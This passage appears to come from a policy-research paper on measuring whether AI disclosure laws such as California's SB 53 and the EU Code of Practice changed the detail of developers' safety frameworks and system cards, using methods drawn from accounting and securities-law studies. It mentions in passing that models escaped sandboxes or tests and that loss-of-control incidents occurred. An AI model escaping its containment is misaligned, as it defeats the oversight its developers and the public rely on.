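Safety frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk, so they contain no uncovered topics to compare with the covered ones. Testing the claim that developers dropped definite promises for fear of the penalty therefore requires other comparisons.

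### Large and small models from one developer

Most leading developers sell a range of models. The largest probably exceed SB 53's compute threshold, and the smallest may not. Comparing models from the same company, such as Anthropic's Opus and Haiku lines or Google's Pro and Flash, holds the legal department, safety team and competitors constant.

The EU's lower threshold makes the comparison more useful, because it creates three bands:

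| Training compute | Full duties under SB 53 | Presumed systemic risk in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | No | Yes |
| Under 10^25 | No | No |

Comparing models in the top two bands is one of the few ways to separate the effects of the two laws clearly, because these models face the same European duties but different Californian ones. If detail changed in January 2026 for the top band only, California's law is a more likely cause than the EU's.

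Outsiders can't fill in the table. AI21 Labs once disclosed a training run of 6 × 10^23 operations, far below either threshold, but developers rarely publish such figures for the models that matter. Regulators aren't in a much better position. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the heaviest European duties for depending on what developers declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to verify claims such as compute use. The Californian total also includes reinforcement learning, so a model that looks small may have crossed the threshold in later training.

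Even with perfect data, large and small models differ in how dangerous they are as well as in how the law treats them. Developers test small models less, so they have less to report about them, and they also have less to hide. Subtracting the change in small models' documents from the change in large models' documents removes these differences if they stay constant. They probably didn't stay constant, because the largest models became much more dangerous in 2026 while some small ones were still harmless.

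Developers also tend to treat their models alike. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in a single card, so comparing the two models' cards could not show a difference. A company that builds a template to satisfy SB 53 for its flagship will probably use it for its next small model too, so the law would improve the card of a model it doesn't cover.

### Signatories of the European Code

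The EU's Code of Practice has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Seven of the developers in the table above have signed it and four haven't. Meta is the only American company among the four.

The list of signatories has changed. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories in August 2025, whereas the European Commission's page lists 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter. The Commission adds names as it confirms them, and signatories can withdraw at any time, so an analyst should keep dated copies. Most of the 21 are irrelevant to catastrophic risk, since they include firms that make small or specialised models. Meta should not be counted as a late signatory, because the European code it joined in 2026 was a different one, on labelling AI-generated content, according to Bug's *I Meta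 prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika*.

The larger difficulty is that the law also covers non-signatories. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must show by other means that they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also get more requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The comparison therefore measures the effect of signing the Code, and Meta may be under more legal pressure than the signatories it is compared with.

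Companies also choose whether to sign, and those that already publish a lot have the least to lose by signing. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored 11.2 points more on average than non-signatories. That figure counts xAI as a signatory, although xAI rejected the transparency chapter. It would be just as reasonable to count xAI as a non-signatory, and the published averages then imply a gap of about 19 points.

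*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark that rates language models for use in the public sector, found a much smaller gap. It scored the documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from four signatories. Signatories averaged 27.6 and non-signatories 26.3. The signatories' lead came from information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%). Non-signatories did better on training data, computing and energy, plausibly because more of them release their models' weights, which forces them to document the architecture. Neither study measures detail about dangerous capabilities, so they offer little evidence about the safety chapter.

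Changes in scores are more informative than levels, and the Index provides them for six large developers. Between 2024 and 2025, the scores of the five signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral) fell by 12.8 points on average, while the score of Meta, which did not sign, fell by 29. The difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of signing is −12.8 + 29, or about +16 points.

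This number can't be the effect of signing the Code, because companies prepared their reports before it came out, apart from later corrections. Meta had therefore already fallen behind the companies that later signed. Whatever caused that (perhaps its lack of interest in the Index, or turmoil over Llama 4) could easily have continued after the Code came out, and a study that started in 2025 would have attributed its effect to the Code.

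### A triple comparison

Comparing developers cannot rule out some rival causes, and comparing topics cannot rule out others, so researchers may want to combine the two comparisons, as economists have done for decades. Gruber (1994), in *The Incidence of Mandated Maternity Benefits*, studied state laws that made health insurance cover childbirth. He compared married women of childbearing age with workers unlikely to need the cover, in states with and without the laws, before and after the laws took effect.

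Suppose detail changes as follows, in percentage points:

| | Catastrophic-risk sections | Other sections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Uncovered developers | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference | −8 | −3 | **−5** |

Risk sections lost 6 points more than the rest of the card at covered developers, and 1 point more at uncovered developers. The triple comparison is the difference between these two gaps, (−10 + 4) − (−2 + 1) = −5 points. Comparing covered with uncovered developers first, within each part of the card, gives the same answer.

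This comparison needs only the weaker assumption that, without the law, the gap in detail between risk sections and other sections would have changed by the same amount at covered and uncovered developers. The level of detail can follow different trends in the two groups of developers, and in the two kinds of section. A rushed launch at a covered developer cancels out because it makes the whole card less detailed. A new style of biology test cancels out if every developer adopts it at once.

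The comparison cannot rule out causes that particularly affect the risk sections of covered developers. Withholding details that could help attackers closely fits this description, because covered developers have the most capable models and the risk sections contain those details. If this caution lowered the detail scores of risk sections by 6 points for covered developers and 1 point for uncovered ones, the estimate would be −5 even without a law.

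One remedy is to sort the missing facts as before and count only those that could not help an attacker. Suppose the checklist for risk sections has 50 facts, 10 of them hazardous. Covered developers dropped five facts on average, three of them hazardous, and uncovered developers dropped one harmless fact. On the 40 harmless facts, the risk sections fell by 5 points at covered developers and by 2.5 at uncovered ones. The triple comparison is now (−5 + 4) − (−2.5 + 1) = +0.5, so the effect has vanished. This method attributes none of the hazardous omissions to the law, which is a mistake if some developers were using public safety as an excuse. The true effect could lie between this estimate and the one that counts every missing fact. With a gap this wide, the answer would depend almost entirely on how far one trusts the developers' reasons.

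Factors other than hazard can also change what frontier companies write about catastrophic risk, and their effects could be mistaken for those of disclosure laws. The leading developers were the first to replace question-and-answer tests with trials that are harder to report. The July incidents gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to rewrite their sections on loss of control specifically. A developer may also drop a pledge to pause because its rivals have made none.

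The −5 also can't be attributed to SB 53 alone, because the European safety duties cover many of the same developers and topics. Mistral signed the Code but is probably outside SB 53, while Meta did not sign it but is probably covered by SB 53. They are about the only companies that could help separate the effects of the two laws.

The triple comparison can also subtract too much. Other sections fell by 3 points more at covered developers than at uncovered ones. Subtracting those 3 points is correct if the covered developers were rushed. But if lawyers hired for SB 53 cut figures from the whole card, the 3 points are part of the law's effect, which was then −8 points on the risk sections. The numbers are the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require dated evidence about who edited the cards.

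### When uncovered developers respond anyway

The law's effect on uncovered documents, σ, may be large. A developer publishes one framework for the whole world, so a passage it writes for EU regulators also reaches readers in California. Wan and colleagues observe, for example, that Google's framework added a risk named in the EU Code. Smaller developers copy the leaders' headings and tables, and customers start asking every developer for documents that only some have to publish.

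The best evidence again comes from European sustainability reporting. In *Cross-Border Spillover Effects of Sustainability Reporting Mandate through Subsidiaries*, Kim, Korri and Myllymäki (2025) asked whether the EU's first directive changed how American companies behaved. They compared listed US firms that had an EU subsidiary with US firms that had none, from 2015 to 2020. The first mandatory European reports appeared in 2018. The sample has 9,040 firm-years (one firm in one year), 5,525 of them from firms with EU subsidiaries.

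The outcome was a score from 0 to 5. A firm got a point each for publishing a separate report, covering its global operations, following either of two international reporting standards, and paying for an outside check. The regression compared each firm with itself over time and removed changes shared by all firms in a given year. The researchers also reweighted the comparison firms to match the covered firms in size, profitability, industry and other characteristics.

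After 2018, firms with EU subsidiaries gained 0.255 points more than other firms (t = 3.22), which was about a quarter of their earlier average of 1.00. The gap was statistically significant in each year from 2018 to 2020. Firms with ten or more EU subsidiaries gained a further 0.123 points. US firms whose foreign subsidiaries were all outside the EU showed no significant effect, which makes a general trend among multinationals a less likely explanation.

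Anyone who used all American companies as the uncovered group for the European directive would therefore have underestimated its effect, because σ was positive for many of those companies and the estimate τ − σ was smaller than τ.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. The score depends on the existence and format of a report, which a firm can copy more easily than it can run a trial with 50 participants. The firms with and without EU subsidiaries were also quite different, with many software companies in one group and many financial firms in the other. The United States also announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in June 2017, which may have led companies with European customers to advertise their environmental work for reasons unrelated to the directive.

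The study also suggests a way to detect spillover. If uncovered AI developers are copying covered ones, the documents of uncovered developers with more business in California or Europe should change more. There is no reason to expect that pattern from an industry-wide trend in evaluation methods. An analyst could rank the uncovered developers by how much business they do in those places and use the ones with the least as the comparison group, though there are so few developers that the group might be a single company.

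### What a handful of companies can show

A study could score a hundred cards and still have very little data, because the law covers some companies and not others, and there are only about ten. Cards from the same company resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the law, and ignoring this can make chance differences look like effects of the law. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan assigned imaginary laws to American states at random and tested for effects on women's wages. Standard tests found a significant effect for up to 45% of these laws, when the expected rate was about 5%, because wages in a state change slowly from year to year and the tests treated each year as independent evidence.

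A permutation test like the one on framework revisions avoids this if each company supplies a single number, its change in detail, and the test shuffles which companies count as covered. The test here is one-sided, so it counts only gaps in the predicted direction. With 3 covered companies out of 8, there are 56 possible labellings. If the three covered companies had the three largest falls in detail, only the real labelling gives a gap that large, so p = 1/56, or about 0.018. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with 3 of 8 companies covered, however large the law's effect.

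| Companies in the smaller group | All companies | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 10 | 252 | 0.004 |

Two of these rows correspond to real comparisons. Seven developers have published at least two versions of their frameworks, and Naver is the only one that SB 53 probably doesn't cover, so the smallest possible p-value for a comparison of frameworks is 1/7. For the comparison of five signatories with Meta, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6. Mistral's score fell further than Meta's, so two of the six ways to choose the non-signatory give a gap at least as large as the real one. The estimate of 16 points therefore has a p-value of 0.33.

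A single covered company that hardly reacts can also triple the p-value from its minimum. Suppose the changes at three covered companies are −9, −7 and −1, and those at five uncovered ones are −3, −2, 0, +1 and +2. The covered companies clearly fell more on average, but replacing the −1 with the −2 or the −3 would make the gap larger. Three of the 56 labellings, including the real one, therefore give a gap at least as large as the one observed, so p is 0.054 instead of the minimum of 0.018.

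Even a small p-value shows only that the gap would be unusual if coverage were random. But SB 53 covers companies with very large models and large revenues, and either of these could cause the gap.

### Why the revenue threshold doesn't help

When a rule applies above a cut-off, researchers can often compare cases just above it with cases just below. For example, students who scored 50 and 49 on an entrance exam are almost the same, except that only the first got in. SB 53's $500 million revenue cut-off seems to allow the same comparison, since a company with $510 million in revenue should be much like one with $490 million.

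The method needs many cases near the line. Even if ten frontier developers had revenues spread evenly below $1 billion, only two would fall between $400 million and $600 million. Many of these companies are private and don't publish accounts, so an outsider may not know which side of the line they are on. AI revenue can also grow so fast that a company spends little time near the line. A company that earned $300 million in 2025 and tripled its sales the next year would go from well below the line to well above it.

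The definition of a large developer further complicates the comparison. Affiliates' revenue counts (Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025), so a laboratory with almost no sales is large if it belongs to a big enough group. Two companies with the same research budget and product can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of who owns them. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2026 gets the full duties on 1 January 2027, the same day New York's RAISE Act takes effect.

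Frontier developers below the cut-off already have to publish the basic transparency report and be accurate about catastrophic risk. Comparing developers on either side of the cut-off could therefore at most show the effect of the extra duties on those above it, such as publishing a framework and summarising risk assessments.

### Checks, and a plan made in advance

Some checks can reveal a bad comparison, though none can prove that a comparison is sound. The simplest is a placebo test, in which the analyst pretends that the law arrived on a date when nothing happened. March 2025 would work for SB 53, because no publication duties were then pending in California. If covered developers already appear to diverge from uncovered ones in that month, the trends weren't parallel. The 16-point gap between Meta and the signatories is an accidental example. A placebo estimate near zero is reassuring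 only if it is also precise, which is rarely possible with eight companies.

Placebo topics work the same way. SB 53 shouldn't change how fully a card reports its coding benchmarks, so an apparent effect there points to some other cause, or to lawyers editing the whole card. Training data would be a bad placebo, even though SB 53 has no duty on it, because California's training-data law had a deadline on the same day as SB 53, and the EU pressed companies for summaries of their training data in its August 2026 information requests.

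Another useful check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one company at a time. Without IBM, which scored 95, signatories' lead on the Transparency Index shrinks from 11.2 points to about 4. When one company accounts for most of a result, the result is better described as a finding about that company.

Running all these variations also increases the chance of a false positive. Five possible start dates, two ways of classifying xAI, two lists of covered developers and two ways of treating hazardous facts make 40 estimates. If the law had no effect and each estimate had a 5% chance of looking significant, about two would look significant on average.

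The usual defence is to register a plan, which means publishing a dated description of the analysis before the data exist. It is too late for SB 53's first year, but New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and Illinois's audits begin a year later. A plan published before then could fix:

- which developers count as covered, and what to do about those whose compute is unknown
- the list of facts, with each one marked in advance as hazardous or harmless and as covered or uncovered
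- the start date, and how many months around it to leave out
- one main estimate, with the rest labelled as checks
- what result would count against the claim

Scorers shouldn't know whether a card was published before or after the date. Removing the model's name and release date helps, though anyone who follows the field will recognise a card that mentions sandbox escapes as recent. A second team could score a sample without being told what the study is about.

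A plan written in advance can keep the analyst from deciding whether Naver belongs in the comparison after seeing what Naver did, but it can't make the trends parallel or increase the number of developers beyond ten.

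## Using sudden legal changes

Comparing covered and uncovered developers is weaker evidence when they saw the law coming, because they will already have changed their "before" documents in response. Developers can't prepare for an unexpected ruling or veto, so their earlier documents are a much better baseline. Other possible causes of change, such as a rival's launch or a new testing method, are also unlikely to occur in the same week by chance.

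A bill's signing or veto is more informative about the law's effect when people thought it unlikely. Suppose a developer thinks a bill has a probability p of becoming law and adjusts its documents in proportion to that chance. If the law's full effect on detail is τ, the documents already show pτ before the decision. Signing the bill adds the remaining (1 − p)τ, and a veto removes pτ. With τ = −0.10 and p = 0.8, signing lowers detail by only 0.02, while a veto raises it by 0.08.

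### The Silicon Graphics ruling

The main precedent comes from American securities law, where shareholders can sue a company as a group if its statements misled them. In 1995 Congress made these suits harder to bring by requiring plaintiffs to set out facts that strongly suggested the executives had a guilty state of mind, but courts disagreed about which facts were enough.

Shareholders sued Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker, after its revenue grew more slowly than it had led them to expect and its share price fell by more than half. On 2 July 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled that plaintiffs had to show that executives had been "deliberately reckless". Elsewhere, ordinary recklessness was enough. Shareholders usually sue in the circuit where a company has its headquarters, so the ruling mainly protected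 companies based in those western states.

Few people expected this. The Ninth Circuit had been the friendliest to plaintiffs, but the panel of three judges, chosen at random, happened to include two of its most conservative members, as Wang (2020), in *How Does the Legal Environment Shape Qualitative Disclosure?*, explains. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard (2000), in *In re Silicon Graphics Inc*, looked at share prices, which shouldn't move much on news that investors already expect. Prices of technology companies rose on the ruling, especially in the Ninth Circuit and among companies that were more likely to face a suit. (Pritchard had written the Securities and Exchange Commission's brief in the case. The Commission had warned that such a standard would hurt investors, so the result went against his former employer.)

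The ruling also changed the number of lawsuits. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Securities Class Actions and Conditional Conservatism*, cite a finding that suits fell by 43% in the Ninth Circuit and rose by 14% in other circuits. Companies in the Ninth Circuit therefore faced about half as many suits as before, relative to the rest of the country (0.57 / 1.14 = 0.50).

### Fewer forecasts

Many American companies publish forecasts of their own earnings, although no law requires it. Fear of lawsuits could encourage or discourage these forecasts, because companies can face suits both for withholding bad news and for issuing forecasts that turn out wrong.

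In *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, Houston, Lin and colleagues used the 1999 ruling to test which effect was larger. They paired 467 companies in the Ninth Circuit with 467 similar companies elsewhere and compared the four years before the ruling with the four years after. Before the ruling, the two groups were about equally likely to issue at least one forecast a year. Afterwards, the Ninth Circuit companies were about 6% less likely to do so, according to the American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). Three years after the ruling, they averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 for the others. This suggests that fear of being sued for silence had the larger effect.

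The researchers had matched the companies partly on their earlier disclosure, so the equal starting point is weaker evidence that the groups were comparable than it would otherwise be. The third year after the ruling was also 2002, when the technology crash had hit Silicon Valley hard, and a company in trouble may stop forecasting for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. The researchers therefore checked a 2001 change to Nevada's corporate law that also made directors harder to sue. Nevada companies became less likely to issue forecasts too.

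### Plainer annual reports

Less legal pressure seems to have made companies' annual reports easier to read. In *Shareholder Litigation and Readability in Financial Disclosures*, Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues (2019) measured the readability of annual reports between 1994 and 2014, excluding 1999, using nine formulas, most of them based on word and sentence length. On all nine, reports from the Ninth Circuit became easier to read relative to reports from elsewhere.

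Readability formulas don't measure detail. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, for example, gives a school grade of 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59. Cutting the average sentence from 30 words to 25 lowers the grade by about two, even if the report contains the same facts.

Geography is again the obvious rival cause, since western companies include many technology companies. Ganguly and colleagues compared only companies in states along the circuit's border, such as Idaho and Arizona on one side and Utah and New Mexico on the other. This left less than 3% of their data, but the result held. It became weaker when they added a control for each state's own path over time, but that version is hard to interpret. The ruling affected whole states at once, so such a control, if it used headquarters states, should leave nothing to estimate. Their check on Nevada's 2001 law agreed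 with the main finding, and they found no effect when they pretended that the ruling had come three years earlier or later.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bogging Down Investors*, studied the same ruling and found that annual reports generally became harder to read over the period, but less so in the Ninth Circuit. Someone who looked only at western companies would have seen their reports become harder to read, even though the ruling made them easier to read than they would otherwise have been. The effect was concentrated in companies prone to lawsuits and those that needed more outside financing. Western companies as a group also made fewer negative statements about the future, particularly about risks.

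Wang's study comes closest of these to measuring detail, because it counts words and numbers separately. It covers 582 companies in the Ninth Circuit and 2,013 elsewhere, from 1995 to 1998 and from 2000 to 2003. Wang reweighted the second group to resemble the first in size, profitability and other characteristics, then compared how the two groups changed.

| Outcome in annual reports | Change in the Ninth Circuit relative to elsewhere |
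|---|---|
| Words | −2.1% (significant in one of two versions) |
| Numbers | +2.4% |
| Numbers as a share of the text | +2.9% |
| Unjustifiably positive or negative tone | Less |
| Difficulty of the text | Lower |
| Words expressing uncertainty | No change |

Wang concludes that companies replaced vague statements with exact ones once being exact became less risky. If that is right, a law that makes wrong statements riskier should lead companies to remove numbers, as the commitment and accuracy claims about SB 53 predict.

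The evidence for that conclusion isn't strong. Wang counted every number, including dates, and an annual report can gain numbers without telling investors anything new. The extra numbers weren't necessarily honest either. Other researchers Wang cites found that after the ruling, western companies had to correct their accounts more often and manipulated their earnings more. Figures can therefore become more exact and less trustworthy at the same time. This matters for AI because the share of facts a system card states doesn't show whether they are true.

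### Where the studies disagree

Less fear of lawsuits led companies to issue fewer forecasts, but also to put more numbers and plainer prose in their annual reports. The effects may differ because the two documents serve different purposes. A forecast warns investors early, which protects executives from the accusation that they hid bad news, so it is less useful when that accusation is less dangerous. An annual report is compulsory, and executives mostly worry that something in it will turn out to be wrong, so lawyers fill it with cautious language. When lawsuits are rarer, companies need less of that language.

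This explanation is plausible, but not all of the wider literature supports it. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, studied state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf (derivative suits). After those laws, companies issued more earnings forecasts, the opposite of what Houston and colleagues found. Derivative suits are a different threat from class actions, and the laws took effect at different times in different states, but nobody has shown that either fact explains the contradiction. Schantl and Wagenhofer call the effect of litigation risk on disclosure contentious.

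We therefore can't predict from the accounting literature whether a disclosure law will make safety documents more or less detailed. But the literature is a reason to measure frameworks and system cards separately, because a developer might add facts to one and remove them from the other.

Researchers have also used the 1999 ruling to explain borrowing costs, takeovers, innovation and other outcomes. If enough people test enough outcomes against one event, some will find an effect by chance. Researchers will also reuse the few sudden legal changes in AI, so a study that reports one striking outcome should also report how many others it tested.

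### The Tellabs reversal

On 21 June 2007 the US Supreme Court set a more uniform national standard in *Tellabs*, which made suits in the Ninth Circuit easier to bring again. When a legal change is later reversed like this, the outcome should move one way when legal pressure falls and the other way when it rises, if the law matters. A steady trend, such as growing interest in plain English, would not produce that reversal.

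Chen and colleagues ran this test on conservative accounting, the habit of recognising bad news sooner than good news. They used 27,925 company-years for the first ruling and 19,930 for the second. Conservatism fell in the Ninth Circuit relative to other circuits after 1999 and rose after 2007, and both changes were stronger among companies that were more likely to be sued. Houston and colleagues found the same pattern for forecasts, which western companies became more likely to issue after *Tellabs*.

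Chance is less likely to produce the predicted changes in both directions than in one, though it could. The Supreme Court also overturned a lenient standard in the Seventh Circuit, around Chicago, which should have made suits harder to bring there just as they became easier in the West. Companies in the Seventh Circuit were part of the comparison group, so the gap between the groups may overstate the effect on western companies. The financial crisis also followed soon after the ruling, so Chen and colleagues had to check that their result held without companies that owned many financial assets.

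It is also unclear how completely *Tellabs* undid the earlier ruling. Wang cites evidence that the fall in western lawsuits has persisted into recent years. The readability results also suggest that the earlier ruling's effects lasted. Ganguly and colleagues found an effect of similar size whether they averaged over 2000 to 2014 or stopped at 2002, although about half of the longer period came after *Tellabs*. If annual reports had become harder to read again after 2007, the longer period should have given a smaller effect.

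Another possibility is that companies keep a change after the reason for it has gone. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), an earlier paper with the same main title as Houston's, found that companies add warnings to their statements when their legal risk rises but don't remove them when it falls. Wang's result on uncertain language fits this, although Fu and colleagues found that companies dropped negative statements about risk.

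AI developers may behave the same way. If a lawyer deletes a promised number of trial participants because of SB 53 and a court later suspends the law, nobody has much reason to put the number back. If it stays out, that is therefore weak evidence that the law didn't cause the deletion. If it is restored, that is strong evidence that the law did, because somebody had to act to restore it.

### Canada's greenwashing law

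The closest parallel to a voluntary safety promise may be a company's environmental promise. Canada changed the law on such promises through Bill C-59, which received royal assent on 20 June 2024. Companies must now be able to substantiate claims about the environmental benefits of their business using an "internationally recognized methodology". The company bears the burden of proof, and the penalty can reach 3% of its worldwide revenue. Members of Parliament added this requirement in committee only weeks before royal assent, so companies had little time to prepare.

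The Pathways Alliance, a group of six oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website that month and cited the new law as the reason. Royal Bank of Canada dropped its sustainable finance target in April 2025 and also cited the law. Both cases seem to support the commitment claim, since public promises disappeared after an accuracy rule with a large penalty came into force.

Both cases had other causes as well. Canada's competition regulator was already investigating a Pathways advertising campaign before the bill passed. By the spring of 2025 several large banks, including Royal Bank, had left an international climate alliance as American politics turned against such commitments. Companies that opposed the law also had something to gain by deleting pages publicly, because doing so is an effective protest. The well-known cases also come from companies that announced what they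 had done. Without a count of the companies that left their claims alone, we can't tell how common the response was.

In its November 2025 budget, the Canadian government proposed removing parts of the rules, partly because some companies had slowed their environmental work. Researchers could therefore study the effects of both introducing and loosening the rules, though no study appears to have done so yet. A good study would compare archived websites from three periods: before June 2024, under the full rules, and after the rules were loosened. It would also compare environmental claims with claims the rules never covered, such as those about workplace safety, and Canadian companies with American ones that have no Canadian business. If environmental claims returned only in Canada, the law would be a convincing cause of their loss. If they did not return in either country, climate politics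 would explain at least part of the loss.

### What carries over to AI

The reasoning behind these studies mostly applies to AI, but the available samples are much smaller. Wang had 582 companies under the ruling, all of which filed the same type of report every year. There are about a dozen frontier developers, and they publish system cards when they release models. Most of the American ones have their headquarters in California, so if a ruling affected only one circuit, one of the two groups being compared would be very small.

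Statistical uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of companies. If AI developers vary as much as other companies do, a study of six developers would have roughly ten times the uncertainty of Wang's study, which had 582 affected companies (√97 ≈ 9.8). Wang could detect a 2.4% change in numbers, but a study of six developers would need a change of about 24% to reach the same confidence. On a system card that states 24 facts from a list of 40, a 2.4% change would be about half a fact.

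The legal threat under SB 53 also differs from that of shareholder suits. Shareholders' lawyers earn money by finding false statements, and many law firms specialise in it. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General, who has many other duties, can seek penalties from a developer that breaks the accuracy duty. If halving a large risk of private suits changed the numbers in annual reports by 2.4%, adding a small risk of a public suit might do even less. The Attorney General could still matter more than the small risk of a suit implies, because few of a developer's customers would ignore a headline saying it had lied about biological weapons.

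Shareholders of Google and Meta could already sue over a misleading safety statement if it affected the share price, so both companies were under some pressure to be accurate before SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private when the law took effect, so its accuracy duty should have changed their incentives more. If Google's and Meta's cards lost as many exact results as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, that would be some evidence against the claim that the duty caused the loss.

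### Four legal shocks

A sudden change in AI law is useful if it surprised developers, it affected some documents and not others, and there are comparable documents from shortly before and after it. No change so far has met all three conditions.

| Event | Surprise | Who was affected | Nearby documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | Moderate | Developers of the most expensive models | Anthropic's framework of 15 October 2024 |
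| Federal moves against state laws, July and December 2025 | Moderate | Every developer facing a state law | OpenAI's GPT-5 card; xAI's framework of 30 December 2025; February 2026 cards |
| First enforcement action or official finding | Probably high | The accused developer, then every other covered one | Whatever developers edit in the following weeks |
| New York's law, 1 January 2027 | Almost none | Large frontier developers, nearly all already under SB 53 | Frameworks revised in late 2026 and early 2027 |

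The rival explanations predict different results for each event:

| Event | Legal caution removes detail | Publication duties add detail | Competition or new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 | Promises become more definite | Cards and frameworks say less | No break at the veto |
| Federal moves | Promises become more definite | The least open developers say less | No break at either date |
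| First enforcement action | Others delete statements like the one at issue | Others add facts like the ones left out | No link to the subject of the case |
| New York's law | Frameworks lose exact promises | Frameworks describe their methods more fully | Change unrelated to New York's wording |

#### The SB 1047 veto

Governor Newsom's decision on the bill was uncertain until shortly before the veto. He had voiced doubts about the bill in public that month, but he didn't announce his decision until the day before the deadline. If developers had put the chance of signing at 50%, the veto removed half of the effect they expected the bill to have as law. If they had put the chance at 80% for SB 53 a year later, its signing could have added only a fifth of that law's expected effect.

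The timing of the frameworks makes the veto hard to use as a test. Anthropic published version 2.0 of its framework 16 days after the veto and weakened most of the existing commitments that it materially changed. This is evidence against the idea that fear of the bill had been keeping promises vague. But 16 days is far too short to write a new framework, so most of the text must have been drafted before the veto. OpenAI's next framework came more than six months after the veto. The Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks had also passed by then, so it could have affected the text too.

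Researchers could check whether any developer drafted a stricter or looser version of its safety document to use if the governor signed the bill. Such a draft would come close to showing what the document would have said under the law, but no developer has published one.

#### Federal moves against state laws

A few days before the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws, nobody could have been sure of the result, and the margin was surprising. But a week after the vote, legislators added publication requirements to SB 53. Both events increased expected legal pressure on the same developers, so researchers can't separate their effects using documents from August or September 2025.

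The presidential order of December 2025 threatened state laws with lawsuits but suspended none of them, and a draft had leaked weeks beforehand. If the order had made developers expect SB 53 to collapse, those that disclosed least would probably have stopped preparing for it. But xAI, one of those developers, strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its framework of 30 December. This doesn't show that the order had no effect, because xAI is only one company and had probably done most of the work before the order.

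A court order suspending SB 53 would be a far better test. A judge would choose the date, and the order would lift all the legal duties at once. If an appeals court restored the law some months later, researchers could see how the same developers responded to both losing and regaining those duties. Because the order would free every covered developer, researchers would have to compare topics instead of developers. If the law affects detail, sections on weapons and loss of control should change when the duties are lifted and restored, while sections on coding benchmarks should not. Frameworks might hardly change, though, because the European duties would continue and developers publish one version for everyone.

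#### The first enforcement action

California's Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 as of November 2026. The first case will clarify points the law leaves open, including how the state counts violations and how vague a summary can be before it becomes misleading, so developers' estimates of their legal risk could change sharply in a day.

When a developer is accused of breaking a disclosure law, it is the worst one to study, because it will edit its documents in response to the scandal, on its lawyers' instructions and perhaps under a settlement. The other developers covered by the law make a better test, because all that has changed for them is that they have learned the consequences of breaking it.

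How other developers respond to a lawsuit should depend on the accusation. Suppose the Attorney General sues a developer for failing to run a human trial that its framework had promised. Before the suit, the other developers' frameworks contain 20 promises about trials and 60 about other subjects. A month later they contain 12 and 57, a fall of 40% for trials and 5% for the rest. Competition would not explain why developers cut mainly promises about trials that month, so legal caution would be by far the best explanation. If the suit had instead accused a developer of hiding a test result, the same caution might lead the others to publish more results.

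The prediction depends on the complaint, so an analyst should write the prediction down after reading the complaint but before looking at any edits. The analyst should also separately record the date of the incident that led to the case. If a model escapes from a test in March and the state sues in June, changes made in April are responses to the escape, not the lawsuit.

European regulators have begun to ask questions, which is a weaker signal than a finding. Some of the AI Office's August requests were about safety, and others were about training data and copyright. If researchers knew which companies were asked about each subject, they could compare pages about weapons with pages about training data. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are less helpful because they concerned serious incidents that both companies already had to explain to the public.

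#### New York's law

New York's law is the least surprising of the four. Developers have known its final text since March 2026, which gives them nine months to prepare. Nearly all of them already follow SB 53, so the law adds little beyond the words "in detail" and a higher penalty for repeat violations.

If the publication duty works, developers should add descriptions of their methods to their frameworks, with less change in their system cards. If fear of the penalties has a stronger effect, definite promises should disappear over the same months. Comparing documents from December 2026 and January 2027 would probably miss both effects. The useful baseline is the first half of 2025, before New York's legislature passed its bill, although that is also before SB 53 included publication duties.

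A court might still delay the law at the last minute, or the state might interpret "in detail" more strictly than developers expected. Either surprise would be a better test than the effective date.

### Edits to live pages

System cards make it hard to isolate the effect of a sudden legal change. If a court rules in July and a developer releases its next model in September, the model, the tests and the competition have all changed by the time the new card appears. But a developer can edit a web page on the day of the ruling. Safety policies, FAQ pages and old launch posts all describe commitments or results, and public archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keep dated copies of many of them.

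Edits also hold more things constant. When a developer removes a sentence about an existing model, the model has not become more capable, and nobody has replaced the test that the sentence described. This largely rules out growing capability and changing methods as explanations, which are hard to separate from the law's effect in a series of system cards.

Precise dates can make up for some of the shortage of companies. In an invented example, each of five developers edits its main safety page about once every 100 days, at random. The chance that a given developer happens to edit it in the ten days after a ruling is about 10%. The chance that at least four of the five do so is about 1 in 2,200:

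5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.00046

This is far below 1/7, the smallest p-value possible when Naver is the only uncovered developer. Here the comparison is between editing around the date of the ruling and each developer's ordinary rate of editing, which shows what the developer would probably have done without the ruling.

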